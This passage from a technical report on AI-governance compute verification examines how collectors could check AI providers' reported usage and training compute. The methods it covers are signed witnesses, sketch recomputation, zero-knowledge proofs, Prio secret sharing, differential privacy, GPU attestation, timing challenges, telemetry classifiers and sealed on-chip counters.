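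Tying each random choice to the event's position in the count is safer. If the provider omits request number 700, the next request becomes number 700 and gets the same result, so the provider gains nothing by choosing which requests to omit. With a fixed seed, X depends only on how many events the provider recorded, but the provider can still lower X by omitting many events.

Verifiable randomness is therefore mainly useful for a small device that keeps a counter but no log.

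### Signed witnesses

In 2007, Minos Garofalakis, Joseph Hellerstein and Petros Maniatis studied networks in which many devices send data through intermediaries that add up the results, and any intermediary might report a false total. Their solution, the proof sketch, attaches signed evidence to the sketch.

One method uses an older relative of HyperLogLog that stores a grid of bits. Each device's hash selects one bit and sets it to 1. For every 1 in the finished sketch, the intermediary must supply a witness, which is a signed statement from a device whose hash selects that bit. The intermediary can't forge these signatures, so it can't inflate the count by turning a 0 into a 1. In HyperLogLog, one witness per register would also prevent inflation. A sketch with 16,384 registers would need about 1.6 megabytes of signed statements if each takes 100 bytes.

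The witnesses alone don't prevent under-reporting, because an intermediary can discard one and report a lower number. Garofalakis and colleagues therefore add a second count. To report how many devices detected smoke, for example, the intermediary must also count the devices that didn't. When the total number of devices is known, the two counts should add up to roughly that total. The intermediary can't move a device from one count to the other, because each device has signed its answer. If it drops devices from the smoke count, the sum is too low.

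How much the intermediary can hide depends on the size of the whole population. Suppose there are 1 million devices, 30,000 detect smoke, and the sketches have a standard error of 1%. The standard error in the count of the other 970,000 is then about 9,700. If the collector accepts a shortfall of up to two standard errors, the intermediary could leave out more than 19,000 of the 30,000 devices that detected smoke. A provider could similarly hide most of a small category of use within the error on a large one.

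Applying this to API users is harder still, because nobody knows how many people could have used a provider, and millions of people who didn't use it would have to sign statements saying so. Proof sketches are a better fit for a fixed set of chips, where each chip could sign a statement that it was either training a model or doing something else. If a provider is known to have 100,000 chips and the two counts add up to 80,000, about 20,000 are missing. At that scale, though, the collector could ask for all 100,000 statements and count them exactly.

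### Recomputing the sketch from a committed log

If a provider has committed to its user list, an auditor can rebuild the sketch from that list and compare it with the published one. This is easy with HyperLogLog because the same list and key always give the same registers, and one computer can hash 600 million identifiers in minutes. However, the auditor has to see the whole list, which the sketch was supposed to avoid, so this method suits an auditor who works on the provider's premises and takes only the result away.

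With random recomputation, the auditor sees only a sample of the users. After the provider has published the root of the list and the sketch, the auditor draws users at random. For each one, the provider supplies the identifier and a Merkle proof that it is on the list. The auditor hashes the identifier with the key and checks that the corresponding register is at least as high as this user would have made it.

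If the provider lowered every register by one, the auditor could detect the change only by drawing one of the 24,000 or so users who had set those registers. That is about one user in 25,000, so the auditor needs about 76,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. With 30 hashes in each proof, the sample takes up about 75 megabytes.

Smaller changes are harder to find. Lowering a tenth of the registers by one reduces the estimate by about 9%. If the provider picks registers that each depend on a single user, only about 1,600 users could reveal the change, and the auditor would need about 1.1 million draws. A provider just above a threshold would probably choose a change of this size, so auditors worried about thresholds should recompute the whole sketch.

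The auditor could check that no register is too high with much less work, because the provider would need to produce only one user per register, as with signed witnesses. To show that no register is too low, the provider has to account for every user on the list, because any of them might have had a higher value. Under-reporting therefore takes more work to rule out than over-reporting.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware

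Researchers who measure network traffic face a similar problem. *TRUSTSKETCH* (Cheng, Apostolaki et al., 2024) warns that an attacker who takes control of measurement software on cloud computers can alter its sketches, for instance to create accounting discrepancies. A provider that reports its own usage already has this control.

One approach is to run the sketch inside an enclave, a part of a processor meant to keep other software on the machine from reading or changing its memory. The collector then has to trust the chipmaker and the code inside the enclave. In *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that enclaves are complicated to deploy and don't scale well. They instead propose zero-knowledge proofs, which run on ordinary computers and keep the underlying traffic logs private.

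For a HyperLogLog sketch, a provider would prove that it knows a list of users with the published Merkle root, and that running the algorithm on this list with the agreed key gives the published sketch. The proof has to cover three steps:

1. Hashing the entries and combining the hashes in pairs up to the root.
2. Hashing each identifier with the key to find its register and value.
3. Setting each register to the highest value that any of its users produced.

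This takes about three hashes per user: one for the entry, one on average for its share of the tree, and one for the sketch. A list of 600 million users needs about 1.8 billion hashes. An ordinary computer can calculate these in minutes, but proving a calculation usually takes thousands of times as much work as doing it. If a machine could prove 10,000 hashes per second, the monthly proof would take it about 50 hours. Real speeds vary widely with the hash function, the proof system and the hardware. At the assumed speed, a provider with a log of a billion requests a day would need about four machines to keep up, a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models.

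The collector doesn't have to repeat this work, since checking a proof takes far less time than producing it. It also doesn't need to see the list. The provider can hide the sketch too and reveal only the estimate, which would prevent the collector from testing whether a particular person, such as Ana in the earlier example, has an account with the provider.

A provider willing to produce a proof that covers its whole user list might as well prove the exact number of users. It can sort the identifiers and prove that each is larger than the one before, which shows that the list contains no duplicates. Proving that a sketch was computed honestly is useful mainly when the collector wants to merge the sketch with those from other providers.

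| Method | What the collector must trust | Cost for 600 million users | Does it detect a lowered sketch? | Does it detect an event that never entered the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof sketch | The signatures and the known total population | 16,384 signed statements for each count | Yes, if the shortfall exceeds the sketches' combined error | Yes, within the same margin |
| Full recomputation | An auditor who sees the whole list | Minutes of computing | Yes | No |
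| Random recomputation | A random draw after the provider has committed | About 76,000 entries and their proofs | With 95% probability if every register is one too low | No |
| Enclave | The chipmaker and the enclave's code | Special hardware and a more complicated deployment | Yes | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and the software that checks the proof | A proof covering about 1.8 billion hashes | Yes | No |

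### Users who were left out

Only proof sketches offer any evidence about missing events, and they need a total that a collector rarely has for API users. The users themselves are a more practical source of evidence. If the hash function is public, each user can calculate the minimum value their register should have. The provider could arrange the 16,384 registers in a Merkle tree, publish the root, and send each user their register with a proof of 14 hashes. A user whose register is below this minimum would know that the provider had left them out or altered the sketch.

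However, few omitted users would notice. If a provider with 600 million users left out a random half of them, about 12,000 of the 300 million omitted users would find their register too low if they checked. If 1% of users checked, about 120 would notice, which is still enough for a reliable check. But if the provider left out only 1% of its users, only about 120 of those 6 million could notice. With 1% of users checking, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one did.

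A committed user list is far more effective, because the provider can't give an omitted user a proof that they are on it. If the provider left out 6 million users and 1% of them checked, about 60,000 would discover the omission. Each would need something like a signed usage receipt to convince the collector. When people use the model through another company's app, only that company can check whether it is on the list.

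## Adding up providers' figures without revealing them

Even an honest provider may not want its rivals to see its figures. It has less reason to object to a total for the whole industry, and a total is enough for a government that wants to follow the growth of AI use or plan electricity supply.

A total is not enough to enforce a rule on an individual provider. If three providers' largest training runs add up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, each run may have used 10^26, or one may have used 2.8 × 10^26 and the other two 10^25 each. A law that applies above 10^26 would cover no provider in the first case and one in the second.

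In the simplest arrangement, providers give their figures to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator publishes only the total. This works if all the providers trust the same regulator, which is unlikely when they are in rival states. Several servers can instead compute the total together without any of them seeing an individual provider's figure, but this makes under-reporting harder to trace. If a provider responsible for 150 units out of 1,000 reports only half its usage, the total falls by 7.5%. Whoever collects the total might mistake that for slow growth, and even if they suspected under-reporting, they wouldn't know which provider to investigate.

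### Splitting each figure into shares

In additive secret sharing, each provider splits its figure into random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each server. Suppose providers A, B and C used 300, 120 and 450 units, and there are two servers. All the arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, so 1,300 counts as 300.

| Provider | True figure | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
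|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 712 | 588 |
| B | 120 | 45 | 75 |
| C | 450 | 630 | 820 |
| Sum (last three digits) | 870 | 387 | 483 |

Each provider picks its first share at random and chooses the second so that the two add up to its true figure. Each server adds up the shares it received and sends the collector only the sum. The collector adds 387 and 483 and gets 870, the correct total. Server 1 learns nothing about A's figure from 712, because A's other share could be anything from 0 to 999. Real systems use a much larger range, so the total never exceeds it.

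The method works for any statistic that is a sum. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for such systems, lists averages, histograms and some counting data structures among the possible uses. Providers could also share a Count-Min sketch this way, since it is a grid of totals. The method doesn't work for HyperLogLog, because merging its sketches requires keeping the higher of two numbers instead of adding them.

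### Proving that a figure is in range

The basic method doesn't stop C from submitting 600, which in this arithmetic is the same as −400. The total would then be 20. The servers can't detect this, because the shares of an impossible number look as random as the shares of a valid one.

In *Prio* (2017), Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh describe a system designed to prevent this. Each participant also sends the servers a proof that its figure is valid, split into shares like the figure itself. Barnes and colleagues specify a faster successor, Prio3. To prove that a figure lies between zero and a maximum, Prio3 breaks it into binary digits and checks that d × (d − 1) = 0 for each digit d, which is true only if d is 0 or 1.

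The servers can add numbers they hold only as shares without help, but they can't multiply them. The provider therefore does the multiplications and encodes the inputs and results as polynomials. The servers check at one random point that the polynomials are consistent. If the provider cheated, the two sides of this check are different polynomials, which can agree at only a limited number of points. A figure of up to 10^15 tokens takes 50 binary digits, and the two sides could agree at fewer than 200 of about 18 quintillion points. The servers learn only whether the check succeeded.

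This takes little computing time. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system based on ordinary zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey with 434 true-or-false questions, each participant's device needed 26 milliseconds and the servers needed under 2 milliseconds per submission. Speed hardly matters when five providers report once a month, but it would matter if millions of customers took part.

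The servers choose the random point using a secret key. Barnes and colleagues warn that a participant who knew the key might be able to get an invalid figure accepted. A provider that reports figures therefore shouldn't run one of the servers.

Privacy requires only one honest server, but a correct total requires all of them to be honest. If server 2 sent the collector 283 instead of 483, the total would be 670, and nothing in the protocol would reveal the change. This is a serious weakness if a server's operator wants the total to look low, as a government might if its companies were close to a treaty cap.

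Versions of Prio have already run at scale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used one to collect statistics from contact-tracing apps. The specifications are still drafts. The draft by Barnes and colleagues dates from August 2026 and comes from the Internet Research Task Force, which intends to publish it for information and not as a formal standard. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is a companion draft that covers the messages participants and servers exchange. It assumes two servers and is intended to become a full standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The working group has reached consensus on it, but the October 2026 version still needs revision and must wait for the Barnes draft.

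### A valid figure can still be false

A proof that a number lies in the allowed range does not show that the number is true. C could report 45 units instead of 450 and still produce a valid proof. If the collector sets the maximum at a legal cap, it can check that each provider's reported figure is below the cap without seeing the figure, but a provider above the cap could submit a lower number.

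A provider has less freedom to misreport its figure if the figure must match a log it has already committed to. Suppose C has published the root of a Merkle sum tree, which includes a commitment to its total usage, and also publishes a commitment to each of its two shares. Anyone can combine the two share commitments, and C can prove that the result contains the same number as the root. C can then no longer show its customers a tree that totals 450 units while giving the servers shares that add up to 45.

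The share commitments also prevent servers from misreporting their sums. When the collector combines all three providers' commitments for server 2, it gets a commitment to 483, so the server can't claim that its sum was 283. The commitments have to use the same arithmetic as the shares. This rules out the three-digit numbers in this example but is easy to arrange with large numbers.

C can still leave usage out of the tree, and only customers who check their entries would notice. Customers have no receipts for training compute, so for that figure the root shows only that the number a provider gave the servers matches the one in its own log.

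Customers could also report their usage directly. Each customer would split the total from its receipts into shares and send them to the servers, which would add up the usage of each provider's customers. If the sum for C's customers came to 430 units and C had declared 45, the collector would know that C had under-reported, without seeing any single customer's usage. At the speed of Prio's survey test, the servers could process 10 million customers in less than six hours.

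If customers reported honestly, this sum would be a minimum, since some wouldn't take part. But a rival's employees could inflate it by signing up as customers and claiming usage they never had, so each customer would need to prove that its figure came from receipts signed by the provider. Barnes and colleagues' specification includes no such proof, and adding one would slow the system down.

### Counting shared users under encryption

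A collector can merge providers' HyperLogLog sketches to count people who use more than one provider only once, but it can also test whether some people are in a sketch. Encrypted counting can produce the combined number without showing the collector any provider's sketch.

Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, has a similar problem. Volunteers run its relays, and the same person may connect through several of them. *Distributed Measurement with Private Set-Union Cardinality* (Fenske, Mani and colleagues) presents a protocol that counts the different users who connect through any participating relay and reveals only the count. *Accountable Private Set Cardinality for Distributed Measurement* (Fenske, Mani and colleagues, 2022) extends the work to counting users that the participants have in common.

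AI providers could count their users in much the same way:

1. The providers agree on a hash function and a table with a fixed number of entries. Each user's hash points to one entry.
2. Each provider encrypts a random non-zero number for every entry that has at least one of its users, and a zero for every other entry.
3. The servers add the encrypted tables together, which they can do without decrypting them. An entry now contains zero only if no provider had a user there, apart from a negligible chance that random numbers cancel out.
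4. Each server in turn shuffles the entries and encrypts them afresh. The servers then decrypt the table together and count the entries that aren't zero.

The shuffling prevents anyone from linking an entry to a user, and the random numbers hide how many providers had users in it.

A table for 750 million users might need a billion entries, which would take 64 gigabytes per provider if each encrypted entry takes 64 bytes. The providers could instead count only users whose hashes fall in a chosen thousandth of the range. That leaves about 750,000 people, for whom a million entries (64 megabytes) are enough. Some users would share an entry, so only about 528,000 entries would be filled, but the collector can correct for this. Sampling and shared entries together produce a standard error of about 0.14%, or roughly 1 million people in 750 million.

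Fenske and colleagues built a prototype and report low computing overhead and reasonable bandwidth use. With realistic numbers of participants, the protocol finished in less time than a typical measurement period. Their security proof holds even if an attacker controls all but one of the servers. In 2018 Akshaya Mani and other researchers used an improved version on the live Tor network and estimated that it had about 8 million daily users, four times as many as people had believed. They extrapolated from the small share of relays they ran, which probably added far more uncertainty than the protocol did.

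Advertisers similarly want to count how many different people saw a campaign across several websites. In 2020, Benjamin Kreuter and colleagues at Google published a method for this that combines features of HyperLogLog and Bloom filters. Their sketch is much smaller than a Bloom filter, and servers can merge sketches by adding their entries, which is far easier under encryption than finding the larger of two numbers. The method also estimates how often people saw the campaign. If every AI provider entered each of its users once, the same calculation would estimate how many people use one provider, two providers or more.

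Encryption doesn't solve the problem of matching accounts across providers. It also makes it slightly harder to detect a provider that leaves out users by encrypting zeros in their place, because the collector can no longer compare two providers' registers for shared users.

### How much noise a total can bear

Secret sharing hides the inputs, but people can still infer things about them from the result. Barnes and colleagues recommend combining it with differential privacy, which adds Laplace noise to the total. The scale of the noise is the largest effect the protected item could have on the total, divided by ε. A smaller ε therefore gives stronger privacy but adds more noise.

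Suppose five providers served 400, 250, 150, 120 and 80 trillion tokens last year, for a total of 1,000 trillion. This year the total is 1,100 trillion. The collector adds fresh noise to each total, with ε = 1, and publishes the results. The noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of twice the scale of the noise added to each total.

| What the noise protects | Largest effect on the total | Standard deviation of the noise in the yearly change | Is growth of 100 trillion visible? |
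|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 million tokens | 2 million | Yes |
| One large customer | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | Yes |
| One provider | 500 trillion | 1,000 trillion | No |

Adding enough noise to protect individual customers barely reduces the accuracy of the published totals. But when the noise is large enough to protect a whole provider, there is a 45% chance that the totals will show a fall when there was actually growth.

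The collector could reduce the noise until the growth became visible. The noise scale could be at most about 24 trillion tokens, or 2.4% of the first year's total, if noise alone is to produce an apparent change of 100 trillion no more than 5% of the time. Protecting a provider with up to 500 trillion tokens within that limit would require an ε of about 21. One provider's presence could then change the probability of a result by a factor of around a billion, so the guarantee would be worthless. Meeting the 2.4% limit at ε = 1 would require more than 40 providers of equal size. Differential privacy therefore can't protect one of five providers in an industry total that has to show ordinary growth, though it can protect individual customers.

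The servers should add the noise, because a provider that adds its own could subtract 50 trillion tokens and claim the noise was random. Each server should add the full amount, so that one honest server is enough to protect privacy. With two servers, this makes the total noise about 41% larger.

### Small groups

Unless the total includes enough noise to hide each provider's figure, competitors can learn a lot about one another's figures by subtraction. If only two providers contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. With three, any two that share their figures with each other can learn the third's. Few companies train frontier models, so a total for the largest training runs might cover only three or four of them.

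Even a larger group offers little protection if one provider dominates. Suppose the five figures are 700, 250, 20, 20 and 10. The second-largest provider can subtract its own 250 from the total of 1,000 and learn that the largest has at most 750, which is only 7% above the true figure. The same limit of 750 is far less useful in the earlier example, where the largest provider has 400. Statistical agencies often withhold a total for industrial data if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest company's figure too closely. The servers could apply the same test to the shares and tell the collector only whether the total is safe to publish, although this calculation is more complicated than addition.

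Comparing two totals can reveal just as much. If the servers publish a total of 1,000 for five providers and then 920 for the same month without the smallest, anyone can work out that the smallest reported 80. Barnes and colleagues say that servers should aggregate each Prio3 report only once, and Geoghegan and colleagues removed an option that let the collector request results for the same batch repeatedly. These measures don't help when a provider joins or leaves between months. If the other providers' usage is fairly stable, the change in the total gives a good estimate of that provider's figure. The collector could publish yearly totals instead of monthly ones, or wait until several providers have joined.

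If customers report their own usage, an attacker can create a small group artificially by letting one real customer's report through and filling the rest of the batch with invented customers whose figures the attacker knows. Barnes and colleagues suggest authenticating participants and limiting how often they can report.

### Missing providers and colluding servers

A provider might crash or lose its connection halfway through a submission. In the first example, if C's share reaches server 1 but not server 2, the servers' sums are 387 and 663, and the collector gets a total of 50 instead of 420, the correct total without C. The servers therefore have to agree on which providers' shares they hold before adding them up.

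A provider may also drop out deliberately, since omitting its figure lowers the total as effectively as understating it. The collector should publish the list of contributors with every total and penalise a missing report at least as heavily as a false one. It shouldn't substitute the provider's previous figure, because a provider whose usage is growing could then hide the growth by not reporting.

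With additive sharing, losing one server makes the total unrecoverable. Shamir's secret sharing avoids this by making each figure the value of a line at x = 0. To share 300 among three servers, a provider might choose the line 300 + 50x, where the slope of 50 is random, and give the servers its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 350, 400 and 450. Any two servers can reconstruct the line and recover the 300. Adding several providers' lines gives another line, whose value at x = 0 is the total, so any two servers can recover that too. But any two can also collude to read every provider's figure, whereas additive sharing among three servers would require all three.

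No calculation can reveal that servers have colluded. If the two servers in the first example compare their shares of A's figure, they find that 712 + 588 gives 300, and nobody else can tell. Barnes and colleagues leave preventing collusion to whoever deploys the system. Prio3 allows any number of servers, and each additional independent operator makes it harder for all of them to collude. Under a treaty between two rival states, each could run one server. Neither could then read the figures of the other's companies without the other's help, and the share commitments would stop either from changing the total.

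## Measuring use on the chip

The methods described so far depend on records kept by the provider's own software. The chips also keep counts, whether or not anyone logs the job. These counts could give a collector evidence of work that the provider left out, but the collector can't trust them on today's chips because they reach it only through software that the provider controls.

### What the chips count

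*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic to other chips. Nvidia built these counters to help engineers find faults and speed up programs, and turning their readings into a compute total is harder than it may seem.

Operators watch active time more than any other figure. It is the share of time in which at least one program is running on the GPU. Nvidia calls this "GPU utilization", but training compute is calculated from a different figure, the share of peak arithmetic achieved. Active time can be 100% even when a program keeps only a few of the chip's circuits busy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that GPUs left in a faulty state by a test could show 100% while doing less work than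 normal.

Tensor-core activity is closer to what laws require. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. If an H100's tensor cores run at their peak 16-bit rate for 40% of an hour and are idle otherwise, the chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. The same activity with 8-bit numbers would be about twice as many operations, so the collector also needs to know the number format.

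Memory traffic helps show what kind of work a chip is doing. Writing text one token at a time usually moves more data per operation than training does. Energy use is a rougher guide because energy per operation varies with the number format and the chip. However, sensors outside the chip can check energy use.

Each count starts in the GPU's hardware. Firmware on the GPU reads it, the driver on the server fetches it, and a software library called NVML passes it to a monitoring program, which stores it in a database. An operator with administrator rights can replace the driver, the library or the program, or edit the database. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) adds that the operator can also reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device itself, and that the H100 has no sealed log.

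### What attestation proves

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software or firmware it is running. Nvidia offers it as part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and model so that the owner of the server can't read them. Nvidia has published few of the details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. In outline, it works as follows:

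1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Certificates link the matching public key to Nvidia.
2. When the GPU starts, a small security processor on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the main firmware before running it.
3. The GPU records hashes of its firmware and settings, called measurements.
4. The collector sends a random number. The GPU puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it with a key derived from the identities built into the chip. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
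5. The collector follows the certificates back to Nvidia and checks the signature. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the measurements. If they all match, it can assume that the GPU is in an expected state, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains.

The server's main processor (CPU) produces a similar report about the virtual machine that controls the GPU, and Intel or AMD vouches for that report. The collector therefore has to trust two chipmakers.

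The collector can conclude from the two reports that a genuine Nvidia GPU was running known firmware in confidential mode, and that a known software image had started on the CPU. The reports do not show how much work the GPU has done. A GPU that trained a model all month would give the same measurements as one that sat idle, if both ran the same firmware with the same settings.

A collector could try to close this gap by approving a software image that contains a meter. Attestation would show that the provider had started that image, and the meter could then sign its readings. But Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode turns off detailed profiling and precise timers on the GPU because these could leak a customer's secrets, so the meter would lose some of the most useful counters. It would also miss any work the provider did after shutting the image down or taking the GPU out of confidential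 mode.

Confidential computing also protects the wrong party for this purpose. Its designers wanted to protect a customer from the company that owns the server. A provider that trains its own model in its own data centre is both the customer and the owner, and it is the collector that needs protection. According to Gu and colleagues, the virtual machine can fully configure the GPU, so whoever controls the virtual machine's software also controls the GPU.

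Researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU protections that GPU protections depend on. Monfared and colleagues cite a practical, low-cost attack that affects Nvidia's system. Chipmakers can fix some flaws with updates, but they explicitly don't promise to prevent sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion matters more for a provider with its own data centre than for a tenant who never touches the machine.

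How much confidential mode slows a server depends on the work. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested a server with the mode on and off. With well-configured software, serving a model was about 1–3% slower, and training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours, would have taken at least 3 million more. However, they tested only one server and did not measure traffic between servers, which frontier training needs constantly.

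### Setting the chip a task

Monfared and colleagues instead assume that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. The collector sends the GPU a task and times the response. A GPU that is busy with other work should respond more slowly. The researchers built four kinds of task, each testing a different part of the chip.

In a hash puzzle, the GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target value. It can only guess, so if one input in 8,192 works, it needs 8,192 attempts on average. The researchers chose a memory-intensive hash function to make it hard to pass the task to cheaper hardware. The collector can check the answer with a single hash.

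**Sequential delay functions.** The GPU repeatedly squares a large number. Each step depends on the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a chain, although a GPU can run many chains in parallel. These tasks use the GPU's general-purpose cores.

**Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies two large random matrices, which occupies the tensor cores. In tests on an H100, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication took about 7 × 10^13 operations. The collector can check the product by multiplying the matrices by random vectors instead of by each other. One check misses a wrong product at most half the time, so the five checks the researchers used all miss it at most once in 32 times. Together they take about 1/2,000 as much arithmetic as the original multiplication.

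**Memory residency.** The collector fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the tests on an H100. At an unpredictable moment it sends a fresh random number, and the GPU must compute a hash that depends on both the number and the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection.

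For the first three tasks, the decision rule uses the average time per round. The collector sends a batch of tasks, starts a timer, and stops it when a single combined answer comes back. It may subtract a fixed allowance for network delay. If the GPU should complete at least λ rounds per second, it passes when

average time per round ≤ 1/λ.

With λ = 0.5, the limit is 2 seconds. Rounds of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 seconds average 1.9, so the GPU passes. The published algorithm averages only the rounds with a valid answer. A GPU that failed to answer a fourth round would still pass, so a collector would need a separate penalty for missing and wrong answers.

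The number of rounds needed depends on the task. Times for hash puzzles follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. After 400 rounds, the average has a standard error of 5%, which is just small enough to detect a 10% slowdown in a GPU. The delay functions' times vary much less, so they need fewer rounds.

All four tasks slowed down when the chip was doing other work. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, hash puzzles took somewhat longer when a model with 1.1 billion parameters was also running, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. The delay functions slowed down most when the other program used the general-purpose cores. On the H100, larger models slowed matrix multiplication more. The memory test gave the clearest result, with answers taking over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was held outside the GPU. A model with 72 billion parameters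 left too little room for the test's 60 gigabytes of data, and the answers became visibly slower.

For detecting under-reporting, the tasks are most useful on chips that a provider has declared idle. If the provider claims that 2,000 GPUs are unused, the collector can send tasks to all of them at once, so that one idle GPU can't do another's task. With the first three tasks, the provider could pause its hidden work while the GPU ran the task. Sending tasks continuously would prevent this but would take up the chip's capacity. Pausing helps less in the memory test, because the data has to be in the GPU's memory before the question arrives. The data block would have to be larger on newer chips, since 60 gigabytes would leave more than 130 gigabytes free on a B200.

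In ten-minute tests, all three continuous tasks noticeably increased power and memory use, and the hash puzzles and delay functions clearly reduced the number of tokens a model could produce. The memory test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the model, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory. This is acceptable on an idle chip, but a provider could hardly spare that much memory on chips that serve customers.

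Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". They set no formal threshold for telling a busy GPU from a free one and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. Their competing workloads were models answering requests on one GPU, so the results don't show how the tasks would perform on a cluster during a training run.

### Recognising training from telemetry

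A provider may admit that a chip was busy but report training as serving customers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether ordinary chip readings can tell the two apart. It used nine NVML readings, taken once a second, including active time, memory use, power, temperature and clock speeds. None of them reveals the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job. A more detailed profiler that other researchers have used makes jobs 13 to 54 times slower.

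Researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, using up to eight GPUs at once. The runs included training, serving AI models, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the readings to train a random forest, a program that takes the most common answer from many decision trees. The method relies on the extra energy that the backward pass uses in training.

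When the operator acted in good faith, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. When the operator disguised its training, accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar cases fell to 43–87%. The method fails altogether if the operator can falsify the readings.

Even at the good-faith error rate, most alarms could be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs that the provider has mislabelled. The classifier would flag about 99 of them, along with about 303 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The collector could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more training. It could instead combine readings from a whole job, which helps only if the classifier doesn't make the same mistake throughout the job.

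New hardware also causes errors. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but classifiers trained on consumer GPUs often did worse than chance on data-centre chips. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* examines a method that learns only the power pattern of language-model training, so it could work without examples of every other kind of work. That study used a single GPU under controlled conditions.

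Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify correctly, because generating attempts at a task involves the same work on the chip as answering customers. A classifier could correctly identify what each chip was doing and still count most of a model's training compute as customer use.

### Counters that the provider can't alter

Rahman and Tajdari state that their results would hold against an operator who controls the machine only if the hardware prevented the operator from switching off the readings, changing them at the source or feeding invented ones to the collector. No current GPU offers this protection, but engineers have proposed several ways to provide it.

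With authenticated telemetry, the chip signs each reading with a key that the operator can't extract, which prevents the operator from altering or inventing readings on the way to the collector. Each reading also carries a serial number, so the collector can detect when one is missing, but can't tell what the chip was doing at the time.

A sealed counter would fill that gap. It only goes up, and neither a restart nor new software can reset it. Suppose an H100's counter stands at 4.0 × 10^21 operations on 1 January and 4.9 × 10^21 on 1 February. The chip then performed 9 × 10^20 operations in January, about a third of its theoretical maximum. That total is complete even if the operator sent no readings in between, and the provider can't lower it by leaving a job out of its log. The counter would still include work that the rules exclude, such as recomputation to save memory, and it wouldn't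 show which model the operations were for.

James Petrie has proposed a version that works like a prepaid electricity meter. Thousands of small security blocks on the chip each hold a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Whoever issues the allowances therefore knows the maximum amount of work the chip can have done. Ansari estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

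*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. FlexHEG puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. The guarantee processor can record the work and sign statements about it. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing key and can no longer sign statements.

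Guarantee processors in different devices could exchange signed records and add them up. A provider could then prove that it had trained a model with less than 10^26 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. It could also prove that no model trained on a given set of devices had used more than that amount. This is stronger than a zero-knowledge proof about the provider's own log, because the hardware makes the record and the provider can't choose which jobs to enter. A provider could still leave work out by running it on chips that lack a guarantee processor, and Petrie and colleagues accept that some such chips will always exist.

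Ansari rates the readiness of these mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. The ratings have no separate entries for authenticated telemetry or sealed counters; the closest entry is on-chip metering.

| Mechanism | What the collector learns | How work could still go unreported | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry classification | Whether a job looks like training | The operator falsifies readings or disguises the job | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
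| Commercial attestation | Which firmware and software started | Attestation doesn't count work | Near-term |
| Attestation that can resist a state | The same, with stronger protection | Attestation doesn't count work | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of a whole workload | Facts about a declared job, such as its total compute | The provider runs the job elsewhere | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | How many operations each chip performed | The provider uses chips without a meter | Requires R&D |
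| FlexHEG | Signed totals for jobs and models | The provider uses chips without the device | Requires R&D |

Two of Ansari's April 2026 assessments need updating. He wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against evasion, but Rahman and Tajdari did so in June. He also repeated an earlier finding that confidential computing couldn't cover several GPUs at once, but Asad and Grunseid have since run it on eight. Neither result changes the ratings for metering or FlexHEG, which still lack working prototypes.

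### Objections to trusted counters

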